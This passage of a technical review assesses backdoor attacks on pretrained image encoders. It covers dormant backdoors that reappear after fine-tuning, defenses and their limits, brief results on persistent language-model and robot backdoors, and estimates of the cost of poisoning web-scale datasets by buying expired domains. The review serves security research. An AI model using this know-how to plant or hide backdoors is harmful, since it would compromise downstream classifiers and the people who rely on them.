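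The experiments cover six datasets and four encoders: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. In the main tests, the attacker's images and the user's didn't overlap. With a ResNet-50 and RESISC, the ASR was 99.5% after the attacker planted the backdoor, 0.01% after the attacker hid it, and 87.1% after the user fine-tuned the encoder on clean data. The fine-tuning changed the encoder substantially, as its accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, fell from 75.6% to 29.0%.

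Two further tests added a change of domain. In one, the attacker used RESISC images and the user used UC Merced, another aerial dataset with 21 classes. In the other, the user trained on tissue images from some Camelyon17 hospitals and tested on images from another. The table gives flip rates.

| Encoder | Downstream dataset | Poison-then-Hide | Best earlier targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | UC Merced | 87.5% | 17.9% (FAB) |
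| CLIP | UC Merced | 48.9% | 0.6% (Latent Backdoor) |
| DINOv2 | UC Merced | 39.7% | 5.3% (FAB) |
| ResNet-50 | Camelyon17 | 71.8% | 63.3% (Hibernated Backdoor) |
| DINOv2 | Camelyon17 | 40.5% | 23.2% (FAB) |

The advantage over older attacks is large on UC Merced but much smaller on Camelyon17 with a ResNet-50, where the confidence intervals overlap. The plain ASR there was 91.9%, 20 points above the flip rate. The paper's headline ASR of "up to 97%" comes from Camelyon17 without the change of hospital. Two earlier attacks, FAB and Hibernated Backdoor, also exceeded 97% in that test, so earlier attacks don't always fail under full fine-tuning. All three attacks scored between 52% and 54% on SVHN, the house-number dataset.

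The DINOv2 results are the most relevant to self-supervised pretraining, because the ResNets had learned from labeled images and the CLIP encoder had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. DINOv2's flip rate of about 40% on both datasets is lower than ResNet-50's, but still high enough to make a classifier unsafe.

The accuracy figures seem inconsistent with Jin and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP is harder to attack because its features shift more. After tuning on RESISC, the CLIP encoder's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.2%, while the ResNet-50 lost most of its original ability but kept more of the backdoor than CLIP did.

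### How clean is the hidden encoder?

The ASR of 0.01% before fine-tuning is weaker evidence of dormancy than it looks, because the hidden ResNet-50 model classified only 2.1% of clean RESISC images correctly, about what guessing among 45 classes would give. A classifier that can't recognize parking lots, the target class, may also fail to label triggered images as parking lots, even if the encoder already places those images near images of real parking lots.

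Training a linear head on the hidden encoder would test this, but Jin and colleagues don't report doing so. If the trigger didn't change the head's predictions but full fine-tuning then restored the backdoor, a frozen-encoder test would have understated the danger. If the trigger did change the head's predictions, the backdoor would be persistent but not really dormant.

The attacker designs the optimized trigger to fool fine-tuned copies of an ordinary encoder, so it might also fool a user's model that has no backdoor, as BLTO's trigger does. The missing control is a clean encoder fine-tuned on the user's data and tested with the same trigger.

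One defense experiment indirectly tests whether the trigger would work equally well on a clean encoder. The defense, MIMIC, trains a suspicious encoder to imitate a clean one. After MIMIC and another round of ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR on RESISC fell from 87% to 19.9% when the defender treated the hidden encoder and to 6.7% when they treated the fine-tuned model. If the trigger worked equally well on clean encoders, the ASR should have stayed near 87% in both cases. Poisoning the encoder therefore probably accounts for most of the RESISC result. There is no similar check for SVHN or Camelyon17.

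### Why the backdoor returns

Whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning depended heavily on the trigger. On RESISC, Jin and colleagues compared their optimized pattern with random noise, a wave pattern and Latent Backdoor's trigger. The other patterns could also produce a high ASR right after planting, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect.

The backdoor also seemed to survive better when the encoder had learned the user's task in advance. The encoder learned the backdoor quickly, reaching an ASR above 90% while its clean accuracy on RESISC was still around 20%. When the researchers fine-tuned versions saved at different stages, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have a higher ASR afterwards (correlation 0.54). They conclude that the backdoor becomes embedded in the same features as the clean task. However, the more accurate versions had also trained on the backdoor for longer,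 which could have strengthened it in other ways.

The earlier analysis of training steps also suggests that a backdoor is more likely to survive if the encoder has already learned the user's task. Such an encoder causes fewer errors once the new head fits it, so clean training changes its features less. Task learning alone was not enough for Hibernated Backdoor, which had 68.1% clean accuracy on RESISC before fine-tuning and still mostly failed.

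The hiding stage contributed little to the backdoor's survival. On SVHN, removing the part of the objective that suppresses the trigger lowered the final ASR only from 59.2% to 52.4%. The suppression may hide the backdoor without removing it, and clean training may then undo the suppression. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how this happens.

The theory instead addresses whether a trigger designed on simulated models should work on the user's model. Let d₀ be the distance between the two models' starting weights, ρ the largest difference between their gradients, η the learning rate and L a limit on how quickly the gradient changes with the weights. After T updates, the distance between the models is at most

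$$d_T \le (1+\eta L)^T d_0 + \frac{\rho}{L}\left((1+\eta L)^T - 1\right)$$

If this distance is small enough, the trigger must still work. The attacker benefits from data resembling the user's because it keeps ρ small, which lowers the bound. But the bound grows quickly with the number of updates. With ηL = 0.01, the starting distance is multiplied by about 2.7 after 100 updates and by about 21,000 after 1,000. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing for a long training run, even though the attack survived such runs in practice.

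### Defenses and limits

Several defenses reduced the ASR only temporarily. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, lowered the ASR of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 to 20.1%, but also cut its accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%. More clean training restored the accuracy but brought the ASR back up to 47.6%. A defender who measured the ASR only right after pruning would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

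DECREE, a detection method that looks for a small patch that makes an encoder give different images nearly the same features, flagged none of the five backdoored encoders. It may be poorly suited to a faint pattern spread over the whole image. CLIP-Inspector, a method made for CLIP, flagged all five attacked CLIP models and reduced the attack success rate to 2.2%, about chance, while keeping clean accuracy at 95.1%.

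The attacker also needs to know a good deal about the user's task. They must expect it to include the target class, and they need images resembling the user's, although 3,000 were enough on SVHN. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks, and even a change of visual style can defeat it. An encoder prepared for SVHN had a flip rate of 45.2% after fine-tuning on SVHN's photographed digits, but 0.04% after fine-tuning on MNIST's handwritten ones. The MNIST classifier was 99.4% accurate, so poor learning doesn't explain the failure.

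Users can also erase the backdoor by accident. In a separate RESISC test, the ASR fell from 99.7% to zero when the user's data included clean, correctly labeled copies of all the non-target images the attacker had poisoned. With a quarter of them included, the ASR averaged 46.7% but varied widely between runs. An attacker who takes images from a popular public dataset risks the user training on the same ones.

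Training fewer weights doesn't necessarily help the user. In a single test on a ResNet-18, fine-tuning with low-rank adapters updated about 2.5% of the parameters and left the ASR on SVHN at 55.0%, about the same as after full fine-tuning.

### Language models and robots

Attacks on other kinds of models can also survive fine-tuning, but they don't settle the question for image encoders. P-Trojan, the gradient-aligned attack from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, kept 99% to 100% of its original ASR after training on other tasks, but the user's data in those tests also included clean examples of the attacked task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a language-model backdoor triggered by input length still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. *Inject Once Survive Later* plants backdoors only in the parts of robot-control models that fine-tuning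 barely changes. On one set of simulated tasks, the average ASR after fine-tuning was 95.3%, compared with 42.2% when the attacker altered the whole model. Those stable parts include the vision network, so for the image encoder this is closer to a frozen-encoder test than to thorough retraining. The robot attack counts as successful if the robot fails its task, which is easier to achieve than making a classifier choose a particular class. In both the P-Trojan and robot experiments, the attacker trained the model before releasing it, which someone who only posts images online can't do.

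### Could poisoned images alone do this?

Latent Backdoor, NeuBA, Hibernated Backdoor, FAB and Poison-then-Hide have the same limitation. All five require an attacker to train or alter the model before its release, and none plants a dormant backdoor just by adding images to an unlabeled dataset.

The closest results for data poisoning are the CIFAR-10 backdoors that still mostly worked after full fine-tuning, though they weren't designed to resist it. Similar backdoors on ImageNet-100 lost most of their effect. A poisoned backdoor can therefore persist, but these triggers already worked with the encoder frozen, so the backdoors weren't dormant.

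A data poisoner could copy only part of Poison-then-Hide, most plausibly the trigger design, because the attacker can do it on their own models. BLTO already designs its trigger on simulated pretraining, and an attacker could in principle extend the simulation to include fine-tuning. That would take a lot of compute, and the victim's encoder might still learn the trigger differently. The hiding stage is harder to copy because it requires control over the training objective after the backdoor is in place. A backdoor planted through data poisoning and designed to last would therefore probably still be visible in a frozen-encoder test.

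Before trying to build a more persistent attack, it would be simpler to test the strongest existing poisoning attacks, BLTO and Noisy Alignment. Researchers could fully fine-tune encoders poisoned with each attack, along with clean encoders, and test them all with the same triggers.

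## How are pretrained encoders used in practice, and which test resembles that use?

Many users keep the encoder frozen, as the developers of the newest general-purpose encoders intend. Other encoders work well only after full fine-tuning. Linear probing is therefore a realistic test for only some uses. The poisoning experiments also differ from real pretraining, above all in the share of images the attacker controls.

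### Encoders built to stay frozen

Meta trained the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families of encoders on unlabeled images and wanted their features to work without fine-tuning. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy users lose by keeping a *DINOv2* encoder frozen. On ImageNet, full fine-tuning raised the largest model's accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%, or from 86.7% to 88.9% with larger images. They concluded that fine-tuning is "optional".

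In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) present a single frozen encoder as the normal way to use their model. Several tasks can share it, so a device computes an image's features once and passes them to a small head for each task. Full fine-tuning would give each task its own encoder, so the device would have to run them all. With the encoder frozen, DINOv3 outperformed specialized fine-tuned systems at object detection and segmentation (labeling every pixel). The poisoning experiments described earlier all classify whole images, so they don't show what a trigger would do in detection or segmentation.

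Researchers who apply these encoders often keep them frozen. *Revisiting Birds Eye View Perception Models with Frozen Foundation Models* (2025), a study of perception for driving, uses a frozen DINOv2 because fine-tuning would take significant computing resources. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) trains only light heads on a frozen encoder to analyze brain scans. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) tests whether the largest DINOv3 encoder can be used frozen instead of adapting an encoder to chest X-rays. The head trained on the frozen encoder had about 2.1 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion in the encoder.

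Some uses need no trained head. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new image by a vote among the labeled images with the most similar feature vectors. DINOv2 reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet this way, three percentage points below its linear head. Siméoni and colleagues also used DINOv2's vectors to group similar images when they assembled the training set for DINOv3.

The backdoor test that most resembles nearest-neighbor search is the entanglement ratio, the share of a triggered image's neighbors that belong to the target class. When Li and colleagues strengthened CTRL's trigger, this ratio started falling before the trained head's attack success rate (ASR) did. A very strong trigger might therefore work against a linear head but not against nearest-neighbor search, in which case linear probing would overstate the risk.

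### Encoders that users retrain

Masked autoencoders are the clearest case for full fine-tuning. Oquab and colleagues measured 76.6% accuracy for a large masked autoencoder with a linear head and 49.4% with nearest neighbors. Since full fine-tuning raises the accuracy of such models to about 85%, few users would have good reason to keep them frozen. Saha and colleagues' test of SSL-Backdoor on a masked autoencoder was realistic in this respect, because they fully fine-tuned the model.

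Users also retrain encoders that work well frozen. *DinoDental* (2026), a benchmark of DINOv3 on dental images, compares a frozen encoder, full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters, and describes all three as "widely used". In one of its fine-tuning setups, the encoder's learning rate starts at 0.00003, a tenth of the rate for the rest of the model. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned BadEncoder's encoders at 0.0003, the same rate as in pretraining. Their test may therefore overstate how quickly a user who fine-tunes at a lower rate would erase a backdoor, although the dental models trained for far longer, at 20,000 updates.

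The choice between linear probing and fine-tuning can also depend on whether the user needs privacy or protection against attacks. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods using a clean CLIP encoder. Linear probing was much more accurate under differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. The two methods did about equally well with bagging, a defense that trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and takes a vote, but linear probing needed orders of magnitude less time and storage. Fine-tuning did much better with randomized smoothing, which protects against small changes to an image by averaging over many noisy copies of it.

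These papers show that frozen encoders and full fine-tuning are both ordinary practice, but none of them measures how common each method is.

### Is full fine-tuning free?

Sha and colleagues call full fine-tuning a "zero-cost" way to remove a backdoor because they consider it a necessary step in adapting an encoder. *Secure Transfer Learning*, however, argues that users with limited computing power can often train only the last few layers, since computing gradients for the whole network takes too much memory.

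The right assumption depends partly on the encoder's size. Training with AdamW, a common optimizer, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter in 32-bit precision, for the weights, their gradients and two running averages. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and needs less than 0.2 GB for these. DINOv3's largest encoder would need about 107 GB, plus memory for the intermediate results on each image. Running it frozen takes about 27 GB, or less at lower precision.

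Limited computing power is therefore a strong reason to freeze the largest encoders, but a weak one for the ResNet-18 used in most backdoor experiments, including most of those in *Secure Transfer Learning*. But users also have reasons to freeze encoders they have the computing power to retrain. The stroke study kept DINOv3 frozen even though it used a mid-sized version, and anyone who wants to share one encoder among several tasks has to leave its weights unchanged.

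Users who plan to fine-tune can't rely on a test of the frozen encoder either, at least when the encoder comes from an untrusted publisher. Backdoors like the one Jin and colleagues built can stay dormant until fine-tuning.

### Removing a backdoor without full retraining

*Secure Transfer Learning* proposes a defense called T-Core for users who can't retrain the encoder. One part of it looks for channels, the separate feature detectors within each layer, that contribute little to the user's task. The defender first damages the classifier on purpose, changing only the parameters θ_norm of the normalization layers, which rescale each layer's outputs:

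$$\max_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$$

Here 𝓛 is the classification loss and 𝒟 is the user's labeled data. This continues until training accuracy drops below 20%. The defender then restores the classifier by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, using a subset of the labeled data that they trust:

$$\min_{m}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{trusted}};\, m \odot \hat\theta), \qquad 0 \le m_k \le 1$$

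where θ̂ stands for the damaged encoder's weights and ⊙ means that each m_k scales one channel. Channels that help restore accuracy keep high weights. The defender goes back to the original encoder and removes the 10% of channels with the lowest weights, then trains a new head. Alternatively, they can reset those channels to random values and train them along with the head.

The researchers tested five attacks on ResNet-18 encoders with a three-layer head. Two of the attacks, BadEncoder and DRUPE, tamper with the encoder. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) followed by clean accuracy. The ranges cover six pairs of pretraining and downstream datasets.

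| Attack | Downstream dataset | No defense | Channels removed | Channels retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-10 | 36.5% / 82.9% | 2.9% / 65.9% | 2.7% / 85.8% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet-10 | 58.5% / 82.4% | 2.6% / 63.6% | 0.4% / 84.5% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 44.9% / 75.3% | 2.5% / 50.8% | 0.7% / 62.4% |
| CTRL | STL-10 | 9.9% / 52.2% | 2.9% / 48.1% | 0.3% / 51.0% |
| CTRL | GTSRB | 6.5% / 66.8% | 0.6% / 55.1% | 0.2% / 84.5% |
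| BadEncoder | Four datasets | 97.6–99.6% / 64.9–80.8% | 0.0–3.5% / 53.1–64.6% | 0.4–3.3% / 66.6–92.2% |
| DRUPE | Four datasets | 80.5–98.1% / 58.4–76.4% | 1.9–5.2% / 52.6–74.1% | 0.0–4.0% / 72.1–92.2% |

Without a defense, the poisoned encoders were much less dangerous than the tampered ones, and CTRL on STL-10 was no better than chance. Sha and colleagues had earlier measured an ASR of only 0.2% for BadEncoder from STL-10 to CIFAR-10 with the encoder frozen, but the encoder released by BadEncoder's developers reached 98.9% in the same direction. Sha and colleagues' version of the attack therefore probably failed for some reason other than the change of dataset.

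Removing channels stopped every attack but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points for SSL-Backdoor, 19 for CorruptEncoder and 24 for CTRL on CIFAR-10. Retraining the removed channels recovered all of the loss for the first two attacks and about half of it for CTRL. But retraining them is partial fine-tuning, and even the filtering step has to pass gradients through the encoder. On a ResNet-18, filtering took 106 seconds and about 3.5 GB of memory, so a user who can run it could probably retrain the whole network too. The study doesn't compare filtering with full fine-tuning of the same encoders, so it doesn't show whether filtering has any advantage.

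### How many images would the attacker need?

Most of the poisoning experiments changed 0.5% to 1% of the pretraining images. That share would be 710,000 to 1.42 million of the 142 million images used for DINOv2, and 8.4 to 16.9 million of the 1.689 billion images in the main part of DINOv3's data.

At these poisoning rates, the experiments probably overstate the risk. When Saha and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class, the trigger worked on 34.0% of non-target images with ImageNet-100, where the poisoned images made up 1% of the data, but on only about 2% with the full ImageNet, where they made up 0.1%. The lower poisoning rate may not explain the whole drop, because the 2% figure comes from a single target class and the full ImageNet has ten times as many classes to which a misclassified image could be assigned.

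An attacker might need fewer images if success depends on their share of the target class. Suppose 10,000 of DINOv2's 142 million pictures show a certain dog breed. If an attacker added 10,000 poisoned ones, they would make up half of that breed's pictures but only 0.007% of the dataset. The full-ImageNet result suggests that a high share of the class isn't enough for SSL-Backdoor, but newer attacks might do better. Zhang and colleagues report that the size of the pretraining set makes little difference to CorruptEncoder. However, they pretrained mainly on about 130,000 images because of limited computing resources, and DINOv2's dataset is more than a thousand times larger.

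Much lower poisoning rates have worked on other kinds of models. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a dataset of about 400 million image-caption pairs, and got a CLIP model to misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites a language-model backdoor that survived later training after an attacker poisoned 0.001% of the pretraining data. But CLIP's captions act much like labels, and a language model can learn the harmful output directly from the poisoned text. Image-only pretraining has no text to poison, so these rates are weak evidence about it.

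An attacker may also struggle to find enough pictures of the target class, a problem that doesn't arise in small experiments. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL put the trigger on real photographs of that class, and the laboratory versions needed several hundred. Poisoning 0.5% of DINOv2's data would take 710,000, which may be more than exist for a narrow class. This is much less of a problem for CorruptEncoder, which can make any number of poisoned images from three pictures.

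### Getting poisoned images into a web-scale dataset

An attacker can cheaply place some poisoned images in a large dataset. Many such datasets are lists of links, and each user downloads the pictures. Two of the largest, LAION-5B and DataComp CommonPool, work this way (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). If a website's domain registration has lapsed, anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures at the old links.

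Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
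| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |

For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of the images in LAION-400M and at least 0.1% in COYO-700M, compared with the laboratory poisoning rate of 0.5%. Reaching 0.5% of LAION-400M would take most of its expired domains, and not all of them are for sale. In LAION-2B-en, all the expired domains together would provide less than 0.5%. Many more links have stopped working. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions that a large portion of LAION-5B's images is no longer available. An attacker can use a dead link only if they can take over the address it points to.

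Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used this method on two of the datasets and found none. After they warned the maintainers, integrity checks were added to six of the ten datasets, letting users verify that a downloaded image matches the original. These checks detect images replaced after the maintainers collected them, but not images that were already poisoned at that point.

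An attacker's route also depends on where the encoder's developers get their images. The DINOv2 team downloaded images from links in a public web crawl, so an attacker could in principle have poisoned them by buying expired domains. DINOv3's images came mostly from public Instagram posts, so an attacker would need to upload a very large number of pictures. Siméoni and colleagues also mention encoders for fields such as histopathology and remote sensing. These train on tissue slides or satellite images, which an outsider can't poison just by posting pictures online.

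### What curation would remove

The experiments put every poisoned image straight into the pretraining set, whereas real developers filter their images first. Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion web images, removed near-duplicates and kept pictures that resembled those in trusted collections such as ImageNet. If poisoned images had passed this selection at the average rate of about 12%, an attacker would have needed to place roughly 6 million of them in the original pool to make up 0.5% of the final dataset.

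The selection also limits how many pictures can enter for one class. For each training image in the standard thousand-class ImageNet, the developers retrieved the 32 most similar web pictures. A class has about 1,300 training images, so even an attacker who poisoned every picture retrieved for one class would contribute at most about 41,600 pictures, or 0.03% of the final dataset. Other trusted collections that include the same class could add more.

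Removing near-duplicates would probably weaken the SSL-Backdoor attack in particular. A photograph with a small patch pasted on it is nearly identical to the original, so if both are in the pool, the filter may keep only one.

Curation could sometimes help the attacker, though. ImageNet is public, so an attacker can make poisoned pictures resemble its images, which makes them more likely to be selected. DINOv3 balances its training data across visual concepts, which would give pictures of a rare target class a larger share of the training set than of the raw pool. Overall, experiments without curation probably overstate the risk, but no one seems to have tested a poisoning attack on a pipeline like these.

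In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) argue that automated curation leaves LAION, DataComp and DINOv2 open to poisoning. They propose adding a filter, trained on an existing model's features, that separates clean images from poisoned ones. It worked well against the three adversarial attacks they tested, but it could miss a new kind of trigger because it learns from known attacks.

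### Larger encoders and stronger triggers

It is harder to tell which way the use of small encoders biases the results. Most experiments used a ResNet-18, often with 32 × 32 images, while DINOv2's largest encoder has 1.1 billion parameters and DINOv3's has 6.7 billion. A larger network might learn a rare trigger from fewer examples, or separate the trigger from the object more cleanly. Both DINO models learn partly by matching crops of the same image, so the usual explanation for how a backdoor forms could apply to them. DINOv3 uses eight small crops and two large ones per image, which might suit crop-based attacks like CorruptEncoder. Jin and colleagues attacked DINOv2 by tampering with its weights, so their result doesn't answer this question.

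Many users download a smaller encoder that the developers distilled from the largest one. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, distillation on clean images removed nearly all of the backdoor. Oquab and colleagues distilled their smaller models with essentially the same procedure they used to train the large one. If they also used the same images, the smaller models would be trained on any poisoned images too, and distillation would offer little protection.

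CTRL worked well on CIFAR-10's low-resolution images but poorly on larger images in several tests, so its CIFAR-10 results probably overstate the risk. However, a patch trigger can keep its effect on larger images if the attacker scales it up with the image.

CTRL's main results also depend on a trigger that is twice as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. This is realistic when the attacker uploads a digital file, which they can edit freely. The results overstate the risk when the trigger has to stay invisible to a person checking the image, or when the attacker can't control how a camera records the trigger.

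### Matching the test to the use

| Use | Closest test | Existing evidence on poisoned encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with a frozen encoder, such as DINOv2 or DINOv3 | Linear probing, or frozen-encoder evaluation with the user's own type of head | Most published results, on much smaller encoders |
| Nearest-neighbor search | Share of a triggered image's neighbors that belong to the target class | A few measurements, mainly on CIFAR |
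| Detection or segmentation with a frozen encoder | The same task with triggered images | None in the studies discussed here |
| Training only the last layers | Partial fine-tuning of the same layers | None without an added defense |
| Low-rank adapters | Training the same adapters | None; one test on a tampered encoder |
| Full fine-tuning of a view-based encoder | Full fine-tuning with the user's learning rate and number of labels | A few results, all with SimCLR |
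| Masked autoencoder | Full fine-tuning | One experiment, with SSL-Backdoor |
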